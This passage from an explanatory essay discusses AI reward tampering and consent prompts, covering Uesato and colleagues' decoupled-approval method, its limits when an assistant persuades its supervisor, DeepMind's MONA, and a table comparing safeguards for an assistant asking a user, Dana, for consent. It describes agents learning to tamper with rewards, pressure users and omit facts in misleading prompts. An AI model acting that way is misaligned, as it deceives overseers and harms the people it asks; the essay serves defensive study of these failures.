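The last factor is zero because it equals the sum of π(k) ∇ log π(k) over all *k*, which is the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, and that sum is always 1. The inflation therefore has no effect on the average update, and the policy improves as if nobody had tampered with the scores. Uesato and colleagues also tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world, where standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still did their task well.

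The proof assumes that tampering shifts every score by the same amount, which Uesato and colleagues say is not true in many realistic cases. It is usually not true of persuasion. If an assistant convinces its supervisor that people need a firm push, the score for pressing rises but the score for honesty does not. The inflation then depends on *k* and no longer drops out. No method can handle every kind of corruption, because if an agent could overwrite all the scores with the same number, there would be nothing left to learn from.

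The supervisor must also judge each request accurately, including its longer-term effects. The supervisor may get this wrong, since outsiders greatly underestimated how hard it was to refuse in the experiments where people handed over their unlocked phones. An honest supervisor with the same bias would approve requests that put too much pressure on Dana, and decoupling would train the assistant to make them.

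In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind published a related method, MONA. It trains an agent on an overseer's judgment of each step rather than on the results that follow, so the agent has no incentive to set up a trick over several steps. This would remove the direct reward for Dana's yes. It helps less against a trick that fits into a single step, such as a misleading prompt. If the overseer doesn't notice what the prompt omits, the assistant will learn to omit it.

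Human review in advance is more practical for consent prompts than for many other uses of AI, because a company may need only a few dozen prompts and people could review each one before any customer sees it. Uesato and colleagues call it impractical to have a person score every action an agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Reviewing the prompts wouldn't control when the assistant asks or whom it asks, unless the reviewers approved those choices too.

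A developer can combine all four approaches, since they fail in different places:

| Condition | Rules on the request | Burden of proof | Probability threshold | No gain from a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | Puts required facts on the screen; can't show that Dana took them in | Northway must show what it told her; may collect empty declarations | A test question helps, unless the assistant can coach or let her retry | No reason to hide facts, but none to explain them |
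| Competent | Can ban requests at night; can't detect sedation | Proof may require medical data | Needs outside evidence, such as a nurse's report | No reason to pick a weak moment, but may still hit one by chance |
| Uncoerced | Limits repeated requests and preselected boxes; misses her employer | Northway can show that its own terms allowed a refusal; can't rule out outside threats | Test questions reveal nothing about threats | Removes the asker's motive for pressure, not the employer's |
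| Within scope | Requires a separate box for each purpose | Northway must produce the wording she accepted | Can estimate what she took the words to cover | No reason to ask too broadly; Northway may still stretch the answer |
| Not withdrawn | Can require a notice and an easy route; can't show that the route works | Northway must keep evidence of consent; a lost phone call may still be missing | A fresh check helps only if the withdrawal has reached the log | Helps if someone other than Northway handles withdrawals |
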